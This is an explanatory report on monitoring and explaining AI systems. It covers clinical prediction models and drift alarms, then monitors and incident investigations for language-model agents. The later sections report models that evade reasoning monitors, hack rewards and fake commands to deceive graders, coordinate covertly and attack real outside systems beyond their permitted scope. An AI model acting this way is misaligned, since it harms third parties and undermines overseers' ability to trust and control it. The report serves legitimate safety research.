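The new version did better in every system, but at least 74% of the visits it flagged were still false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital could not safely copy another system's threshold. Results for the old version had varied even more. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

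*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medicines among the new version's inputs, so the model might also pick up on treatment that doctors have already started. Wong and colleagues checked for this by counting only scores from before a clinician first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as by ordering antibiotics or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

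Alerts can also affect the sepsis labels that researchers later use to evaluate them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version came into use, which suggests that this effect was not large. The study can't show why the new version is better, because Epic changed the type of model, the labels and the local training at the same time, and nobody tested these changes separately or traced individual predictions through the trees.

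### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another warning was that the AUROC was only 0.805 for the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 for the NIH images alone.

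The combined score was higher because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34% of the X-rays showed it, than at NIH, where 1% did. Suppose that a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half right. If a is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b the share of other images that come from NIH, then

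AUROC = (a + b) / 2

Here a is about 0.92 and b is about 0.80, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a program, which is higher than the network's score within either hospital.

The researchers trained a second network solely to identify which hospital each image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images. Activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to the network's answer, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. Most other regions could also be used to identify the hospital. Because the maps describe the second network, they show that the images contained information about the hospital but not whether the pneumonia network used it.

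Better evidence came from changing the training data. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the difference between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
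| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored at the two training hospitals, but in Indiana they scored lower than with balanced data. The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the scores at the training hospitals leave little doubt that the networks used the difference between hospitals to make their predictions. This fault came from training data that made the hospital a useful shortcut, unlike the failures of underspecified models, which depend on the random seed.

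Networks could identify with 100% accuracy which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray. The researchers discovered why by looking through the images. The emergency department used a different make of scanner, which stored its pictures with black and white reversed.

Similar shortcuts appeared in networks that detected COVID-19. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* summarises a study of these networks by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). The networks appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals because they relied on confounding factors, features that accompany a disease in the data without being signs of it. The investigators examined the networks with saliency maps, which highlighted text markers and other areas outside the lungs. Such maps can mislead, but the team also used a generative network to redraw X-rays from one group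 to resemble the other, which exposed differences between the two sources of images.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) describes a test that needs only a model's outputs. The researchers redefined the positive group to include patients with other kinds of pneumonia. A network that responds to pneumonia in general should do at least as well on the altered data, while one that responds specifically to COVID-19 should do worse.

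### How a drift alarm works

All these tests needed correct diagnoses, but a drift alarm needs only the model's inputs or outputs. Engineers can build a simple one as follows:

1. Choose a reference period in which someone checked the model's accuracy.
2. Divide a variable, such as age, into bands and record the share of patients in each.
3. Calculate the shares again for a recent period.
4. Combine the differences into one number.
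5. If the number exceeds a threshold, look for what has changed and test the model again on newly labelled cases.

A common choice for the fourth step is the population stability index. If qᵢ is the share of patients in band i during the reference period and rᵢ the share in the recent period, then

PSI = Σ (rᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(rᵢ / qᵢ)

The two factors always have the same sign, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out. The reference shares below come from a Canadian hospital system, and the recent ones are invented:

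| Age | Reference share | Recent share | Difference | ln(recent / reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | 6% | 20% | 0.14 | 1.204 | 0.169 |
| 35–65 | 32% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.223 | 0.018 |
| 65 and over | 62% | 40% | −0.22 | −0.438 | 0.096 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.283 |

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift, so this result would set off an alarm. If the recent shares were 12%, 38% and 50%, the index would be only 0.078, even though the share of young patients had doubled. Chance also raises the index in small samples. With 100 patients in each period and no real change, it would still average about 0.04.

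The table shows which age groups changed but not why. A new sports clinic, the closure of a geriatric ward or a mistake in recording birth dates could all produce the same index. The alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

### A pandemic that the AUROC missed

The reference shares come from *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* by Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), who studied 239,235 chest X-rays from before and during the first months of the pandemic, with a network that detects 14 conditions. An X-ray has too many pixels to compute a separate index for each, so they used another network to compress every image into 512 numbers and added the classifier's 14 outputs. They then compared these lists between two periods with a statistical test, which pools the images from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random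 into two groups, and measures how often the groups differ as much as the actual periods do.

When COVID-19 arrived, the test detected the change after a delay, while the average AUROC hardly moved. The stable AUROC did not show that the network could handle the new disease, because it covered only 14 conditions and COVID-19 was not one of them. The correct answers came from a program that searched radiologists' reports for those 14. Everyone already knew the cause of this drift, so the researchers did not need to analyse the classifier's internals.

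Kore and colleagues also deliberately changed the mix of patients. Averages over all 14 conditions were the least sensitive measures, while scores for single conditions changed more but were noisy. The drift test detected additional patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of the sample, but additional patients over 65 had to make up 30%. It detected an increase in male patients once they made up an additional 40% of the sample, with 4,000 images in each period. It never detected the increase with 500 images, so a small hospital might wait months to collect enough X-rays for an alarm.

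Drift can also make an accuracy check misleading. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a hospital accepts an alert system only if at most 10% of its alerts are false. The rate is 8% for men and 20% for women. Each month, staff check 90 alerts for men and 10 for women, in line with the hospital's patients, and find

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2%

If women later make up nine in ten patients but staff keep the old sampling plan, they will still measure a rate of 9.2%, although the true rate will be 18.8%. An alarm triggered by a change in the proportion of women would alert staff that the sample needs changing.

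In other studies, accuracy did fall when the data drifted. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. When the researchers gave it images from another make of scanner, other age groups or another department, the drift test detected the change and the AUROC fell. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) adapts control charts, which factories use to detect when a measurement leaves its normal range. In simulations with 100 images a day, the charts detected a change from adults' to children's X-rays and from one hospital's data to another's.

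The experimenters in both studies introduced the changes themselves, so they already knew the cause. A hospital would have to search for the cause of a drift, and Kore and colleagues conclude that no trustworthy automatic method exists for finding it.

### Alarms on shifting attributions

Some monitoring systems try to narrow the search by following feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs. A popular method, SHAP, divides up the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. For a score that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the share of input j is

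φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

where wⱼ is its weight, xⱼ the patient's value and x̄ⱼ the average value in the reference period. The system averages the sizes of these shares over many patients and sounds an alarm if they change too much.

Suppose a sepsis score has a weight of 0.5 for temperature and 0.4 for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. In the reference month, patients typically differ from the average by 0.6 °C and by 1.5 units of lactate. Multiplying each weight by the typical difference gives attributions of 0.3 for temperature and 0.6 for lactate. In a later month, the typical difference in temperature is 1.8 °C, so its attribution rises to 0.9 and exceeds that of lactate.

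The alarm correctly indicates that temperature now accounts for more of the differences between predictions, but the model works as before because its weights have not changed. The recorded temperatures have changed, perhaps because of a flu outbreak, a faulty batch of thermometers or a new policy on whom to measure. The attributions explain the predictions in a limited sense, but not why they shifted, so an engineer must still examine the patients, instruments and records.

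This kind of alarm improves on the stability index by ignoring changes in inputs that the model hardly uses. But as long as the model and the reference values stay fixed, the attributions depend only on the inputs. If a new virus causes fevers without bacterial sepsis, the same temperature may mean a lower risk than before. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, neither kind of alarm will go off, and only correct diagnoses can reveal the error. Kore and colleagues add that statisticians increasingly dispute the use of SHAP to explain features at all.

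### Is validated performance enough?

Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a hospital needs an explanation of a model that has passed good tests. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that it often does not. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that medicine has repeatedly gone wrong by trusting a plausible theory over a trial. He therefore wants developers to prove a model's accuracy for a specific use. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" is too unclear to serve as a requirement, and that people can solve underlying problems such as bias in other ways. The sepsis model supports this point, since its evaluators found the likely causes of its failure by comparing definitions.

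Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that heat maps can mislead doctors in practice. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor can't tell what the network responded to there and may assume it was a sign of disease. Because such explanations can create unjustified confidence in a single decision, the three recommended thorough validation instead.

Cynthia Rudin shares their distrust of such explanations. In 2019 she argued that a simplified account of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, since an account that always matched the model would be just as complex. She proposed that developers instead build models that people can read from the start when the decisions are important. She argues that these models are often as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful variables, such as blood tests. In the sepsis comparison, the trees beat the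 weighted sum, but Epic improved the labels at the same time, so the result does not settle this. Her proposal is also harder to apply to X-rays, where the inputs are pixels. The network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million parameters.

Erasmus and colleagues consider every network explainable and reject the assumption, behind much of this debate, that greater accuracy means less explainability. They also find it odd to conclude that a very accurate system cannot be trustworthy, since accuracy should count in its favour. They agree with Krishnan that other solutions exist, but do not think this makes defining interpretability pointless.

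Models that pass validation for a bad reason are the hardest cases for its defenders. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the network might also do well on data from other hospitals, yet miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. A separate test on patients without tubes would expose the fault, but only if someone thought to run it.

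Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar danger in 2015. A model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A held-out test would have confirmed the prediction, but sending these patients home because of it could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule the model had learned.

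London could fairly answer that a proper trial would test the model in its intended use, where both faults should appear. But the trial may find them only after they have harmed patients. A readable model, or a reliable account of a network's mechanism, could suggest what to test before the trial. The comparison with aspirin is also limited, because the drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a metal token on an X-ray can predict disease in one hospital but not in another. Validation therefore has to continue after approval and be repeated in each new place.

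### Legal duties to monitor and to explain

The EU's AI Act treats monitoring and explanation as separate duties. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if they are significantly affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not require an account of the model's internal steps.

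The two duties also cover different systems. Article 72 applies to all high-risk systems, including AI in products that Annex I covers, such as many medical devices. Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and decisions about access to public healthcare, but not the ordinary reading of X-rays. A manufacturer could therefore have to monitor a diagnostic network even though patients have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its results.

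Both duties depend on rules for high-risk systems that do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Legislators postponed the dates in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates for medical devices may not be final. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of the device laws could remove medical devices from the Act.

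In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on monitoring. Under its draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, manufacturers should generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance after release. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre gave drift, bias and invented output as reasons. The guidance is still a draft, but the agency has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

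A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It covers plans that manufacturers submit for future changes to a device, which could include retraining its model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application if the device stays safe and effective. The plan must include performance requirements for the changes.

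US law addresses explanation mainly through an exemption. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, however well its outputs can be explained.

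## Monitors and investigations of deployed language models

A hospital usually learns in the end which patients had sepsis, but developers of language models often have no such answers to check their models' outputs against. This is especially true of agents, which may work for hours and take thousands of actions. However, an agent leaves much more evidence than a risk score does. Developers can examine what it does, what it writes before it acts and what it computes internally.

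### Actions, reasoning and activations

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, and it rewrites a test instead of fixing the program. The commands it ran and the files it changed show what it did, but not whether it thought the test was faulty, misread the request or was looking for the easiest way to pass. The chain of thought may state the reason and reveal the plan before the agent carries it out. The activations may contain a representation of cheating that the agent never mentions.

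A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran a language-model monitor over transcripts of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems. In one transcript, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the systems were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. But with another model's transcript, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing once Anthropic removed the reasoning.

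### Whether the reasoning names the real influence

Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers showed that a model's description of its method can be wrong. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that changed its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that reason at length before answering. They asked each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the suggested option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

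On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

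Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied the same year that such hints are too easy, since a model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down. When the models could exploit a hint only by working through several steps, their reasoning nearly always showed that they had done so. The two results are consistent, because a model has to write out a long calculation to keep track of its intermediate results, but a simple influence can affect its answer without appearing in the text. So if the reasoning behind a loan decision never mentions religion, that is weak evidence that religion played no part.

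### Reasoning that is harder to read

This argument assumes that a model cannot easily choose what its reasoning reveals. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakens that assumption. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that repeats some of the internal computation and so allows more computation between written tokens.

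According to OpenAI, models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade them, so it shows little about how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But even if a model never tries to hide anything, the better it can shape its reasoning, the less an investigator trying to explain a decision can infer from what the reasoning leaves out.

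Investigators use the same records as monitors, so they face this problem too. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how it may become harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

### A probe for reward hacking

Activations provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a monitor that uses them. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended, for example by stealing an answer key or exploiting a fault in the grading program. Training can encourage it, because the model earns the same reward either way.

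The researchers tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Their examples include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem, but also reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task was an evaluation. The rate would be lower if the last two did not count as cheating.

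The researchers wrote simple artificial examples of code, with and without hacking, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other to get a direction, as others do for persona vectors. A monitor can raise an alert when a new activation scores high along this direction. To check what the direction means, the researchers looked for ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design processors to be fast only during a speed test, and another described an image program that cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction does not merely pick out some quirk of the code.

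Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes work on data unlike the data they were built from, and that they catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. The probes need much less computation than having a second model read everything, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway.

The value of such an alarm depends on the share of hacks it catches, the share of runs without a hack that it flags, and how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of runs without one. If half of 10,000 runs contain a hack, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 1% of runs contain a hack, it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. Results on tasks where hacking is very common may therefore make a probe look more reliable than it would be in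 ordinary use. Comparing a probe with a text monitor also requires setting both to the same false alarm rate, because either one can catch more hacks with a lower threshold.

### Whether an internal alarm explains anything

Goodfire's probe supports the claim that a model's activations differ when it reward hacks, and that the difference is related to cheating and gaming a measure. This is narrower than the paper's title, which states that models "know" when they are reward hacking. The difference could be a cause of the hacking, a by-product of it or a response to a task that invites cheating. As with the sleeper-agent probe, only an intervention on the activations could show whether the model hacks because of what the probe detects. An alarm still gives an engineer a place to look and a plausible description of what was happening.

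*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, it never misbehaved, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers identified directions that seemed to carry this suspicion, some as simple as the difference between a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. When they steered the model away from these directions, its stated suspicion fell. Misconduct stayed between 0% and 5% in most settings but rose to 8–9% with some directions. Steering along random directions changed neither stated suspicion nor misconduct.

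This is causal evidence that recognising a test contributed to the perfect score. It does not show how, though Anthropic's interpretation is that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. A monitor that only recorded the model's suspicion of a test would have found it alongside good behaviour in most of the scenarios, which would also happen if the suspicion had no effect. Henry, who builds probes, adds that they detect the presence of concepts, not intentions. He also cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who made a probe miss every case it should have caught, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

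### Why Claude attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, investigators had several incidents of real misconduct to explain. Four involved Claude models in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers three of the four. Anthropic's explanation at the time was that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated.

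In a fuller assessment some weeks later, Anthropic concluded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements. This time the investigators also questioned the models at different points in the transcripts, edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited points, and examined activations.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It had read that a user of the practice system regularly installed a Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It registered the name and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

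The investigators showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement that the system was real. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so something in the context affected its interpretation.

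To find out what in the context affected the model's behaviour, the investigators then inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that models tend to continue a course of action because they have already begun it, and that this also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence.

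### Similar attacks with different causes

Similar experiments on two other models gave different results. One was an unnamed internal research model that, after its practice target shut down, tested whether the internet was real, decided the internet was a sealed replica and broke into an unrelated system. The other was Claude Opus 4.7, which found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The table shows how each model responded to changes in its transcript.

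| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the target is real | Writes more often that the target may be real, but attacks about as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route, though 22% of runs look for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | A fictional company name in place of the real one | Stops in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
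| Internal research model | Its reasoning begins with a statement that the target is real | Stops in 100% of runs, compared with 14% after a neutral beginning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Accesses the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Accesses it in 23% of runs, almost always only to read |
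| Claude Opus 4.7 | A forceful instruction that access is prohibited | Accesses it in 0% of runs |

These are interventions in Woodward's sense, and they separate causes that observing the attacks alone would not. Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission but not to information about whether the company was real. For Mythos 5, the July explanation fails its most direct test. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. If the attacks had depended on a sincere belief in the simulation, they should have become rarer.

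The research model's reasoning seems to have mattered more, since changing its first sentence could turn the attack on or off. This shows that the text can steer the model's actions, but a sentence the investigators wrote may have more influence than one the model would write itself.

The 5.5% figure also shows the risk of explaining too much from a single transcript. In the actual incident, the research model stopped when it recognised the company's name. Someone who had only that transcript might have concluded that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real company, but in most repetitions it carried on.

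Edited transcripts have weaknesses as evidence. The runs start partway through, so the model inherits everything it did before that point. In longer runs, another Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems. Language models also judged most of the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### What the activations added

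Anthropic's investigators used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in sentences, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text. Where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high on the template lens at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real.

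Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The autoencoder's output can include made-up details, and some of it may only describe the text the model was writing. For example, it described the model as "building a justification for continuing" when the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

A comparison for the research model was more informative. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew that its target was real, the model often said no and then carried on anyway. The autoencoder repeatedly described rationalising in 10 of 210 such answers, but did not reliably do so in any answer where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the autoencoder gives such descriptions regardless of how the model answers, but 10 in 210 is a small share.

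No one tested these readings by changing the activations, so they don't show that hidden doubt or rationalisation influenced the attacks. The assessment's firmer causal claims come from changing the text, which requires running the model but not knowing its internals.

### Looking for a cause in training

The edited transcripts show which information affected the models' actions in these situations, but not why training produced models that respond this way. Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared during Mythos 5's training, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. These fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% as training went on, which suggests that training did not generally reward them.

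Anthropic's final training of Mythos 5 omitted some tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and reward the model for giving up. In one experiment, the investigators took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained another version from it with a broader set of such tasks. This version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint. Anthropic concludes that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's conduct. The experiment supports that conclusion better than a comparison of finished models would, because both versions share a starting point. But it compares only one checkpoint of each kind, and other experiments have shown how much two runs can differ by chance.

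### What METR could learn at OpenAI

A larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 did so, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

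The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. But they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Henry points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's report.

The transcripts record the agents' stated aims in detail. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to generate the secret texts they were supposed to capture, but they did not simply submit them because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a text obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built such a check. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

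METR had language models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked to test whether they could deceive the scoring program, though the fakes that METR found were small and obvious. The agents made little apparent effort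 to disguise their reasoning, which makes their reasoning somewhat better evidence than the record of their actions alone would suggest.

This material supports some causal claims well. METR could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it and then used its contents. For example, one agent inspected another's mailbox on the message board, wrote that it would adopt the idea and then set up its own. Hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face after one of them posted a working method. An agent cannot use a password or technique before obtaining it, so the order of events considerably narrows the possible explanations.

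The claim that the agents cheated because their tasks were impossible is plausible but has less support. It fits the agents' reasoning, but METR could not give the same model a solvable task to see whether it would have left the message board alone. Anthropic tried something similar with its research model. When new instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This supports the view, at least for that model, that a model will look for other targets if it cannot quit an impossible task.

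METR's inquiry did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. Anthropic tested eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of them attacked the imitation of Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. Training of that kind can therefore lead a model to carry out such an attack, but the simulation cannot show that it did so with OpenAI's model.

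According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper search for root causes requires that investigators can run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain models with parts of the training data removed. Anthropic's own investigators could do most of this for their incidents, but Anthropic had an interest in the result. It has since given METR wide access to investigate the same incidents independently.

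### From reverse-engineering to practical problems

In 2020, interpretability researchers studying circuits aimed to work out a network's algorithms part by part. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and it measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. These problems include finding out what drove a model's apparent misconduct and using probes to monitor for misconduct.

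Neel Nanda's team had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they performed worse than simpler methods. Henry notes that the team also judged that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. That work used simple directions and steering to answer a practical question about a current model, without needing a map of the circuits involved.

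The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach mixes the aims of improving a measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception, and learning how the model works. Research can achieve either without the other. If researchers have to do both, the post argues, they will favor the measure because progress on it is easier to see. Methods that look inside a model take more effort, yet they must compete on that measure with methods that don't, so projects will survive because they scored well rather than because they produced understanding.

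The post gives the example of the natural-language autoencoder, whose descriptions nobody can trace back to particular parts of an activation. Such a tool could become popular because it helps auditors, even if it makes the model's computation no clearer.

The incident investigations partly support this objection. If researchers had judged their tools only by how much they helped explain the attack by Mythos 5, they would have preferred editing transcripts to any reading of activations. But editing a transcript could not show whether the model had doubts that it never wrote down, and the tools available for that question produced only weak evidence. Better tools may have to come from research that does not help with any current task.

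On the other hand, proxy tasks protect against misleading explanations. Several methods in this field have produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, and requiring them to predict something that a simpler method cannot would have exposed them sooner. The choice of task strongly affects which methods do well. Rewarding correct alarms favours probes, whether or not anyone knows what they detect, while testing predictions of what the model would do after a particular internal change favours accounts of the mechanism.
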